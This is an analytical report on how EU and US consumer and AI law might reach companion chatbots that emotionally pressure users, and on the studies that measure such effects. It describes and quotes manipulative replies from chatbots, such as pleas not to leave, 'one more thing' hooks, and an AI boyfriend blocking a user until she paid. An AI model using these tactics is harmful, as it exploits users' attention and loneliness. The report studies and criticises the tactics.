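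It is harder to show that a companion holds a position of power. The usual examples are a creditor or someone standing in the consumer's home, though attachment can also give one side power over the other. Under the directive, courts must also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Suppose a user tells her companion that her mother has died, and that night it begs her not to leave it too. The company's servers hold the message, but no employee has read it. A court would have to decide whether the company was "aware" of the bereavement. The directive dates from 2005, when legislators had no reason to consider that question.

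Even if the regulator won on all these points, it would still have to identify a transactional decision, because the ban on aggressive practices also requires one.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online intermediaries, has no such requirement. Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". Deciding to log off is surely such a decision, and a plea to stay could make it less free even if the user is just as well informed.

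However, Article 25 applies only to online platforms, which store users' content and disseminate it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit that definition. An app that lets users publish characters for others to talk to may be a platform with respect to that feature, but it would be odd if the lawfulness of a chatbot's plea depended on whether the app also had a public gallery.

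Article 25 also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers, so reading the directive broadly narrows Article 25. If staying in a chat is a transactional decision, the directive covers a chatbot's plea to stay, and Article 25 does not. If it isn't, the directive does not apply, and Article 25 can apply only if the chatbot is part of a platform.

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* cites a recital, or explanatory passage, on interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions". The Commission uses this duty in its preliminary case against TikTok, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). The duty suits slow effects better than Article 25 does, but most companion apps are far too small for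 it to apply.

### The AI Act and significant harm

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two of these bans are close to an effect-based standard for emotional pressure.

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The rest of the test follows the same causal steps as the 2005 directive, but the decision no longer has to be "transactional", so deciding to stay in a chat counts. The ban instead requires that the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

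This threshold excludes the ordinary goodbye plea. The Act is better suited to designs that make people dependent over months, because its preamble includes harms that accumulate over time and mentions psychological health. But the regulator would have to connect the design to the psychological harm, just as the FTC would.

Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can count as manipulative even if nobody designed it to be, for instance because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or because people's feedback during training rewarded them. That could cover the unplanned warmth of many chatbots. But the guidelines are not binding. Although the ban also refers to effects, a company could still argue in court that the word "purposefully" limits it to deliberate manipulation and excludes techniques a system learned by accident.

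The guidelines' examples of psychological harm include a companionship app whose human-like features and emotional cues make users dependent on it, encourage addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. But the Commission accepts that a companion may use such features to be more appealing if it doesn't otherwise manipulate people or foster unhealthy attachment. It would also allow a therapeutic chatbot that subliminally helps people give up smoking, despite the stress of quitting. Permitted and prohibited companions could therefore have the same features and send many of the same messages. They differ in how they affect users, and the guidelines do not specify how much dependence is too much.

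Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Like Article 5(1)(a), it covers a system's effect as well as its objective and has a similar harm threshold. It does not require a manipulative technique, so ordinary affection aimed at a susceptible child could be enough. It is less useful for adults, because the guidelines treat loneliness as something anybody may experience, whatever their social or economic position, and therefore leave it to Article 5(1)(a). This omission makes the ban a poor match for companion chatbots and supports Roeingh's view that the Act's drafters did not have relationships with conversational AI in mind.

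### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the 2005 directive with the Digital Fairness Act, which would keep the substance of the directive's tests and add a chapter of digital rules. As a regulation, the Act would apply directly in every member state without national legislation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that direct application would also let the Commission itself enforce the law in some cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the Act, which would apply twelve months after it enters into force.

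The most important change for chatbots is Article 3(3), which defines continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, describe this as consolidating an existing interpretation, and it would turn the Commission's 2021 guidance into binding law. A regulator could then use the extra seconds that users stay after a chatbot pleads with them not to leave as evidence of a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The dispute would then be over whether the plea appreciably impaired an average user's ability to decide or merely gave them a reason to stay. A good cliffhanger also keeps people watching, so this part of the test would have to distinguish pressure from appeal.

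The rewritten definition of vulnerability in Article 5(3) would cover "disability, age, credulity, or any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that circumstances can make someone vulnerable. A recently bereaved adult would have a much stronger claim to protection than under the 2005 wording. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) complains that "being vulnerable is no longer enough". She advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and argues that exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. Her criticism is persuasive for AI companions, because chronic loneliness may make a person easy to influence without looking like a grave misfortune.

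Article 10 would prohibit traders from running online interfaces in a manner "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or likely to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface, including the maker of a private chatbot. "Manipulate" is broad enough to cover an emotional plea. But "otherwise" suggests that manipulation matters as one way of distorting economic behaviour, so a company would probably argue that the regulator must also prove the distortion. It might also deny, as it could in California, that a generated sentence is part of the interface, but it would probably lose under the Digital Services Act's definition of an interface as any software.

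The Act would also ban ten dark patterns without requiring proof of their effect. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, they include fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion that keeps asking a user to reconsider logging off might fall under the second ban, although the drafters were probably thinking of subscriptions and privacy choices. Domínguez de Olazábal supports the list because regulators have struggled to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation, so it could later ban emotional goodbyes if there were enough evidence.

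The explanatory memorandum limits the new rules to commercial practices towards consumers, which may exclude a free companion that a hobbyist publishes. The impact assessment's preferred option would also have banned personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12, on advertising, omits this ban. A companion's maker could infer from a conversation that a user feels abandoned and choose an advertisement accordingly. A regulator would then have to use the general tests, unless the user was a minor or the company relied on specially protected data, such as health information.

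### An off switch for simulated relationships

Article 17 deals with what the Commission calls addictive design. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), the term had no legal definition at the time. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that it first appeared in the operative provisions of EU legislative proposals with the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act.

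The Article concerns features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain interactions with AI. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports on a leaked draft, is more specific about the AI, describing systems that simulate personal relationships to encourage users to keep interacting. Companies would have to let adults turn such features off.

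The Article combines an effect-based standard with a design rule. It aims to prevent compulsive use, but its duty applies to features that an official can look for. An autoplay switch is simple because a video service works without autoplay. A general assistant could also offer a plain mode without endearments or claims to miss the user. For a companion app, the simulated relationship is the product, so turning it off would leave little that the user came for. The company might then have to separate the relationship from the features that prolong it, such as unprompted messages and pleas to stay. That would be closer to the Article's purpose, but far harder to specify than an autoplay switch.

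A companion could also try to talk users out of pressing the switch. Article 29 would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A good test of that ban would be a chatbot that responded to the switch by asking the user what it had done wrong.

### Who has to press the switch

Domínguez de Olazábal objects mainly that Article 17 leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies deliberately design and test. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She compares the likely result of Article 17 to cookie banners, which companies made so irritating that people blamed the privacy rules.

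She also cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, because people choose whether to answer a consultation and the figure leaves out those who opposed any action. Her argument doesn't depend on it, though. People who have become dependent on a companion are the least likely to turn off its affectionate behavior, so an off switch would probably protect casual users best.

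Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, defends the proposal by saying it gives consumers "more choice and control" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). This is a reasonable defence for the many adults who like their AI companions and do not want the law to make those companions colder. It is less convincing for users who have become dependent, because they have lost that control.

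An off switch could also give companies a defence. Domínguez de Olazábal wants legislators to clarify that a feature can be unlawful manipulation even if users can turn it off. Without that clarification, a company could answer a complaint about its companion's pleas by pointing to a setting the user never opened. Article 17 might then weaken Article 10's protection.

### Whether "addictive" needs a diagnosis

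The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects to the whole category of addictive features. In ITIF (2026), Patrick Grady, the think tank's head of European technology policy, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that nobody can diagnose it, and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. He accuses the Commission of confusing addiction with attention. He adds that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use only raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too.

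The medical part of this objection is accurate but proves less than Grady suggests. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, so the idea of dependence on a digital product has some medical basis. More importantly, consumer law has never depended on illness. Misleading prices are unlawful although they make nobody ill, and Article 17 would require companies to provide a setting whether or not anyone had been diagnosed. The Commission could have avoided the dispute by choosing a less medical word.

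Supporters of regulation can also cite a study by the Institute for Advanced Studies that classifies the addictive features of TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, presented the study. The classification helps drafters specify which features a law covers, but it doesn't show that those features cause compulsion, and findings about social media feeds may not apply well to chatbots.

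Grady's question about books is harder to answer. "Excessive" needs a baseline, and neither the average user's time nor an official's view of how much use is healthy is a good one. Domínguez de Olazábal suggests a better baseline, the user's own intentions, when she objects to companies keeping people online "beyond our intentions". The problem remains, because a reader who meant to stop at midnight but finished the novel at two has also exceeded an intention. But this baseline does separate people who chat for three hours because they want to from people who keep trying to stop.

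The strength of the evidence should also affect the remedy. An off switch would have almost no effect on satisfied users, so modest evidence may be enough to justify asking companies for one. Turning features off by default, as EDRi's adviser prefers, would affect everyone and needs stronger evidence. Grady's objection therefore weakens the adviser's proposal more than the Commission's.

### How lost time became €13.7 billion

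The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Act would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of time lost to unfair practices. According to Eastmoney, the assessment puts the avoided economic losses alone at €88.4 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly €8 billion to €9 billion a year. If the two estimates are comparable, lost time makes up around €5 billion a year, more than a third of the total.

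Businesses would pay an estimated €678 million a year to comply. The benefits would be more than ten times that even without counting lost time, so the case for the Act as a whole does not depend on how the Commission values an hour. That value might matter to the case for regulating emotional engagement, because a plea to stay usually takes people's time but not their money. At an illustrative €10 an hour, the 7,200 hours taken up by a million pleas would be a loss of €72,000 only if users regretted every minute. The total covers everything from hidden prices to subscriptions, with no separate estimate for chatbots.

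Industry groups dispute the need for the law on other grounds. In a joint letter, DigitalEurope (2026) and other associations cite the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which found the evidence not robust enough. That opinion dates from October 2024 and concerns the earlier review of consumer law, so it does not assess the new estimate. Writing for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, Peters (2026) argues that the Digital Fairness Act overlaps with existing EU rules. Apple, Google and TikTok had already told the Commission that current law deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*.

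The companies are largely right about the text of the law on dark patterns in shops and subscriptions, and Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing rules often prohibit such designs. Their argument is weaker for a chatbot that pleads in a free, private conversation, which no existing rule clearly covers.

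## Measuring whether a chatbot changes what users do

To use American unfairness law or European consumer law against a chatbot's plea for the user to stay, a regulator would have to show that the plea changes what users do. It would need both an audit, to show whether companies' chatbots send such messages and how often, and a randomised experiment, to measure the messages' effect on users.

Both methods come from research on online shopping. In 2019 Mathur and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping websites for dark patterns. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz then tested the effects of such designs in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They offered American adults a dubious data protection plan and randomly varied the screens for declining it. About 11% accepted when the choice was plain, 26% when the screens used mild dark patterns, such as labelling acceptance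 "recommended", and 42% when they used aggressive ones that made declining tedious.

### How often companion apps resist a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues used the same two methods to study what happens when users say goodbye to chatbots. They first checked whether people do this at all by searching three sets of existing conversations for phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one. An app that responds only when users say goodbye will therefore miss most departures, but it will reach many of its most engaged users.

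For the audit, the researchers sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the users, chatting for four exchanges before sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classed 37.4% of the replies from the five commercial apps as manipulative and sorted these into six tactics. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies.

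If a company says its product depends on such messages, a regulator could point to Flourish's result as evidence that at least one companion app operates without them. But Flourish has a different purpose and business model from the other apps, so the comparison doesn't show what a commercial app would lose by handling goodbyes the same way.

The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but they were judging the wording of replies, so the audit resembles a content rule and can't show whether a reply influenced anyone. They counted "You're leaving already?" as manipulative, although friends often say it to each other. The audit also doesn't show that the companies wanted these replies. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Users write many such characters, so some of the clinginess may have come from a character's description.

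### What people did after the goodbye

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion chatbot the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then sent one of three prewritten farewells, and Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

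| Jessie's reply | Replies of this type per 1,000 in the audit | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | not counted | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| Curiosity hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 58 | 97.8 | 3.60 |
| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 50 | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Pressure to answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 74 | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 128 | 43.1 | 0.98 |
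| Claim of need ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 79 | 41.7 | 0.93 |

All five messages kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The curiosity hook had by far the largest effect (d = 1.02 for time spent), although it was one of the rarer tactics in the audit. A company that tested its messages and kept the most effective one would probably choose the hook, which is also the reply that looks least objectionable.

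These averages are better to cite than the paper's headline claim that the tactics raised engagement "by up to 14×". In the paper's table, people who received the hook sent nearly 16 times as many messages as those who received a plain goodbye, and stayed about six times as long. The 14 seems to be the increase in messages divided by the plain-goodbye average, rounded down. Multiples of 14 or 16 sound dramatic mainly because people who got a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing afterwards.

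### Why people stayed

A company accused of manipulation will probably say that users stayed because they were enjoying themselves. The FTC would have to count that enjoyment as a benefit. Under European law, the enjoyment would suggest that the chatbot's message gave users a reason to stay and did not impair their decision.

To test this explanation, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate response. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effects, and enjoyment explained none of them. Anger explained some of the extra messages but none of the extra time, perhaps because annoyed people sent a quick retort and left.

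This weakens the company's defence but does not defeat it. Satisfying curiosity can be worth a minute of someone's time. In a later experiment by the same team, people's ratings of curiosity and enjoyment were strongly correlated (0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so it is hard to attribute an effect to one and not the other. The researchers also randomly assigned the messages but not people's feelings, so the evidence about why people stayed is weaker than the evidence that the messages made them stay.

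Guilt explained none of the effects either, which weakens a regulator's argument that a plea works by making people feel guilty. The researchers had thought guilt might not matter much, because no participant had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for two years may well react differently.

Politeness seems to have mattered more. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply, and 42.8% of these people responded courteously. One participant, whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST", and another told Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

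In the same conversations, 75.4% of people said again that they wanted to leave. This could be important evidence under the European test, which requires a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. If people still say during the extra time that they want to leave, the message probably hasn't changed their minds. This would also help the FTC argue that the extra time was a loss to them.

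However, the percentage excludes everyone who ended the chat without writing again, so it does not mean that three quarters of users were kept against their will. A company could also cite it in its defence, since users who say "I'm leaving" and then leave have shown that they could. People sent fewer than one message on average after the claim of need, and for many of them the extra "engagement" may have been just a second goodbye.

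### Ordinary users and missing complaints

The team's next experiment tested whether the hook works only after a relationship has formed. A sample of 1,160 adults, recruited to represent the American population, talked to the chatbot for either 5 or 15 minutes before receiving the hook or a plain goodbye. The hook kept people longer in both cases, and the length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference.

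This finding helps a European regulator because it suggests that the hook works on ordinary adults and not only on a vulnerable group. It is less helpful for proving that companies exploit attachment. If "one more thing" works on users after five minutes with a chatbot, it may work for the same reason it works on someone leaving a shop, which does not depend on attachment.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange between a user and a fictional companion app, then gave ratings on 100-point scales. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 45.6 after a neutral goodbye, 73.8 after the restraint message and 70.0 after the claim of need. After the hook it averaged 43.0, which was not significantly different from the neutral goodbye, even though people recognised the hook as more manipulative. The results were similar when people rated whether the company deserved to be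 sued.

Luguri and Strahilevitz had found a similar pattern with the data protection plan, where aggressive dark patterns provoked a backlash and mild ones did not. An enforcement agency that picks its cases from consumer complaints would therefore probably overlook the hook and hear more about the claim of need, which had the smallest effect on how long people stayed. Companies also have little reason to drop a tactic that works without annoying customers. But these ratings came from people reading about someone else's chat, and regular users might find the tenth hook more irritating than the first.

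### Whether the extra time is an injury

The curiosity hook added about 82 seconds to the average conversation. Over a million goodbyes, that would come to about 22,700 hours, roughly three times the total for the claim of need.

The total is calculated as if every goodbye received a hook, but only 58 in 1,000 did in the audit. If a million goodbyes received the audit's mix of replies, and each tactic worked as well as it did in the experiment, the extra time would be roughly 4,300 hours, less than a fifth of the total. This estimate is better for a case against the industry's current practice, though the total would suit a case against a company that sends the hook to everyone.

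Neither total shows that anybody was injured. For a single user, 82 seconds is trivial. If the hook worked every night, it would add up to about eight hours a year, but the researchers tested it only once per person. The effect also varied widely around the average, with a spread of about 109 seconds.

Researchers could measure injury better by asking people the next day whether they wished they had left sooner. If most didn't mind having stayed, the 22,700 hours would show little more than the product's popularity, but many reports of lost sleep would give the FTC the beginnings of a health claim. On current evidence, the extra time is better proof of a changed decision under European law than of a substantial injury under American law.

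### How a company could attack the experiment

The experiment's most serious weakness is that the goodbyes were scripted. A pop-up told participants that their required time was over and that they would now send a farewell. They picked a line such as "I'm going offline now" from a menu, and it may not have expressed any wish to leave. The experiment therefore shows that the replies prolonged the chat, but not that people stayed longer than they wanted to. Although 75.4% repeated that they were leaving, this is only partial evidence that they wanted to go.

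The participants were strangers who were paid $3, and some may have stayed because they thought the researchers expected it. But people who do online studies for money have a reason to finish quickly, so the bias could be towards staying longer or leaving sooner. The researchers sensibly waited until afterwards to reveal that they would pay a bonus for extra minutes.

A company's expert could also object to the comparison. "I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" closes a conversation, whereas "I want to say one more thing" prompts a polite person to ask what it is and read the answer, so some of the 82 seconds is ordinary turn-taking. A fairer test would include a third group whose chatbot asked a neutral question, such as whether the user wanted a summary of the chat. The chatbot also kept improvising after its assigned reply, telling one participant "I fear being left alone again", so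 the experiment measured the effect of a clingy persona as well as the assigned reply.

In this study, the researchers measured anger and guilt, but not emotional harms such as distress or lost sleep, and they saw each person only once. A longer session also doesn't necessarily lead to a habit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 22% of the people assigned to a companion chatbot reported using it after the study ended, compared with 62% of those assigned to word games.

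A European court might also ask whether results from American adults apply to Europeans. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind experiments on how AI changes people's beliefs and choices, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. British and American results were often similar, while Indian participants usually responded differently. This gives some reason to expect the goodbye results to apply in countries similar to the United States, though the DeepMind team did not test companionship.

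The second goodbye experiment replicated the hook's effect, but the same team ran it with the same kind of chatbot. Evidence from real use is consistent with emotional messages prolonging conversations, but it is only correlational. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) analysed long exchanges between chatbots and heavy users. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Romance may prolong conversations, or users who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn romantic. A company could settle the question with an A/B test on its own users.

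### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Goodbyes are convenient to study because they happen at a known moment, but the "relationship-based deceptive patterns" that Chen and Hiniker describe can be spread over months. Chen and Hiniker group their interviewees' reports under three headings: manufacturing intimacy, fostering co-dependency and violating the user's boundaries. They trace the idea to older designs, such as cartoon characters in children's apps that urge the child to do something.

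In one case of co-dependency, a student told his ChatGPT-based companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" when his life improved. He asked what was worrying it. Another participant's AI boyfriend on the app BIMOBIMO blocked her when they argued. She used up her free messages trying to win him back, and then had to pay for more.

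The argument that ends at a paywall would be the easiest of these to bring under existing law, because paying is plainly a transactional decision. Its effect would also be easy to measure, because the company could randomly switch off the blocking for half its users and compare what the two groups spend.

Chen and Hiniker define these patterns partly by their effect on the user, which interviews can suggest but can't measure. The student might have been just as happy to talk about his companion's worries as about his coursework. To measure the effect, researchers could remove claims of neediness from some users' companions for a month, then compare those users with the rest on how long they talked and whether they were glad they had.

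De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye audit covered only companion apps, but six of the 16 interview participants had their relationship with a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. The Elon survey also suggests that most emotional use in the United States takes place on ChatGPT.

### What a benchmark score can't show

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests for comparing AI models, partly fill that gap. Several now test for attempts to keep the user talking. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test for six dark patterns, including user retention. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of companionship behaviour, has a category for "strategies to keep the user engaged" beyond what a question requires. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) devotes 18 of its 100 prompts to manipulative engagement, but each test covers only a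 single exchange.

The 2026 benchmarks are much larger. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models against nine rules, one of which prohibits "engagement hooks", meaning any tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Across all nine rules, the models failed between 13.8% and 67.3% of the checks. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. In the emotional conversations, the models avoided soliciting continued engagement only 1.7% of the time, according to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*.

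That last figure comes from what models wrote to simulated users, who often put them under pressure, so it doesn't estimate how often models do this in ordinary use. The EUDAIMONIA rates don't reflect ordinary use either, because Huang and colleagues selected messages that had led older models to break a rule and rewrote about two thirds of them to make violations more likely. They also state that a violation marks a behaviour linked to risk, not a demonstrated harm.

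A model can write more manipulative text without having more influence. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model the goal of changing people's opinions on a public policy, and in one of two versions they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another AI model found such techniques in 30.3% of the replies from that version and 8.8% of the replies from the other. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their views, signed a petition or donated money. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion.

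A benchmark would have rated the first version more than three times as bad. Similarly, in the goodbye experiments, the claim of need seems more manipulative than the curiosity hook but kept people for less than half as long. A regulator who relied on benchmark scores alone could therefore pursue the wrong product.

The scores also depend on contested judgements about what counts as manipulative. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ask when an attempt to sustain engagement becomes manipulation. The majority view of their outside experts matched the AI judge's in 83.3% of cases, but the experts often disagreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 depending on the behaviour, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A company facing a fine would emphasise this disagreement in its defence.

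A model's score may also be a poor predictor of how an app built on it behaves. Built In reports that researchers using HumaneBench, a benchmark of respect for users' wellbeing, found most chatbots safe by default but easy to steer into manipulative replies. The maker of a companion app gives the model a personality, a memory and instructions, any of which could change how it handles a goodbye. A regulator would need to test the finished app, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

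Benchmarks are still useful for deciding what to investigate, because they are inexpensive to run and can cover every new release. xAI's Grok models went from the highest failure rate in EUDAIMONIA to the lowest in 19 months. A regulator relying on a single audit would have missed this change. But under an effect-based standard, the regulator would still have to test the suspect replies on people.

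## Measuring dependence, loneliness and other slow effects

A case under American unfairness law or the EU's AI Act would be much stronger if it were based on emotional dependence rather than on longer chats. But dependence develops over weeks or months, and logs don't record it directly. Researchers have tried to measure it with questionnaires, usage records and software that searches conversations for signs of reliance. Since 2025 they have also published several randomised trials lasting two to four weeks.

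### What dependence questionnaires ask

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much distress ChatGPT users felt at being apart from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. They drew on a scale from research into unhealthy attachment to other people. A second questionnaire measured problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages someone's health or social life.

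*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, reused both scales and several others, changing little beyond adding the word "chatbot" after "AI" and removing overlapping questions. Reusing questions makes studies easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the questions work for chatbots. Someone who says they couldn't cope without their husband may mean something quite different from someone who says it about ChatGPT.

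Other researchers have written scales specifically for chatbots. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) lists statements that people agree or disagree with, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" and "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". The items on relationship dependency are reasonably consistent with one another, so they probably measure a single thing, but that thing may not be harmful. One statement is that the chatbot "adds to my social life", so a person whose friendships had improved would score as more dependent.

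*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) developed a scale for bonds with AI companions. It drew 51 candidate statements from 52 interviews, and three experts rated each one for relevance and clarity. This is a sensible way to describe attachment, but it doesn't measure harm.

Anyone enforcing a rule would want a cut-off score above which a user counts as dependent. Researchers usually set cut-offs for clinical questionnaires by comparing people's scores with doctors' diagnoses, but chatbot dependence has no recognised diagnosis. Fang and colleagues compared averages instead. After a week of use, their participants averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. Because most people scored so close to the bottom, a small change in the average is weak evidence about the few near the top, the users a regulator would worry about.

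### Usage logs and conversation classifiers

Logs are more reliable than memory for measuring chatbot use. When Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI assistants, they checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new conversations, which also caught anyone who had switched to a phone. But hours of use are a poor measure of dependence, because a programmer may spend all day with a chatbot and forget about it at the weekend.

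*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenAI's logs with a survey. It compared randomly selected users of ChatGPT's voice mode with heavy users, who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day. Among the 4,076 respondents, heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. The differences were small, and only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. Users chose whether to answer the survey, so the results may not represent either group well.

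The same team ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, without any human reading them. The classifiers used a language model to check each conversation for five broad signs, such as whether the user might depend on the chatbot for emotional support. If one was present, they checked for related, narrower signs, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using pet names. The team found more emotional content among heavy users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of it.

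Phang and colleagues present these results as general patterns and expect some conversations to be misclassified. A regulator could use the results to compare two versions of a product, but not to prove that a particular person was dependent.

The words can also be ambiguous. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes someone who felt sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". A classifier could reasonably flag that as reliance, but the speaker may have been lonely long before they installed the app, and might be worse off without it. No one could tell without knowing about the rest of their life.

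OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses a definition that covers the rest of the user's life, looking for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is difficult to apply because the company mostly sees only what users type. In a later post about recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI says that detecting risks that become clear only over time is a long-term challenge, because the signals may be subtle and spread across many messages. The work described in that post covers self-harm and harm to others, not attachment.

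### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) probably reports the most useful trial for regulators, because the researchers randomised how warm the chatbot was. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday to one of five versions of the same language model. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. The researchers adjusted the warmth in steps with a steering vector, a pattern that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity.

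The researchers wanted to know whether people might come to want the chatbot more while liking it less, as can happen in drug addiction and gambling. They measured liking by asking participants to rate how engaging and likeable each conversation was, and wanting by asking how sad participants felt when conversations ended.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points. But sadness at parting was 6 points higher with the warm versions over the month, and it rose faster with them. People who had talked to a warm version were also more interested in having an AI companion in future.

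These results would help a regulator answer a company that says its users stay because they enjoy the product, but they have weaknesses. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues also ran a test that didn't rely on self-reported feelings, letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. About 44% did so, but the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average.

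From the changes in each person's ratings, the researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of "dependency formation", meaning that they came to want the chatbot more but like it less. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person fell into this group. Those figures imply rates of roughly 25% for the warm version and 21% for the cold one. Most of the people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would therefore probably have shown it with a cold one, and nobody could tell whom the warmth had affected. The finding fits a rule about likely effects much better than one that requires proof that a particular user became dependent.

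It also falls far short of proving harm. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and warmth made no detectable difference to any of the combined scores. For emotional health, the plausible range of effects ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people). That rules out all but a very small average effect over four weeks.

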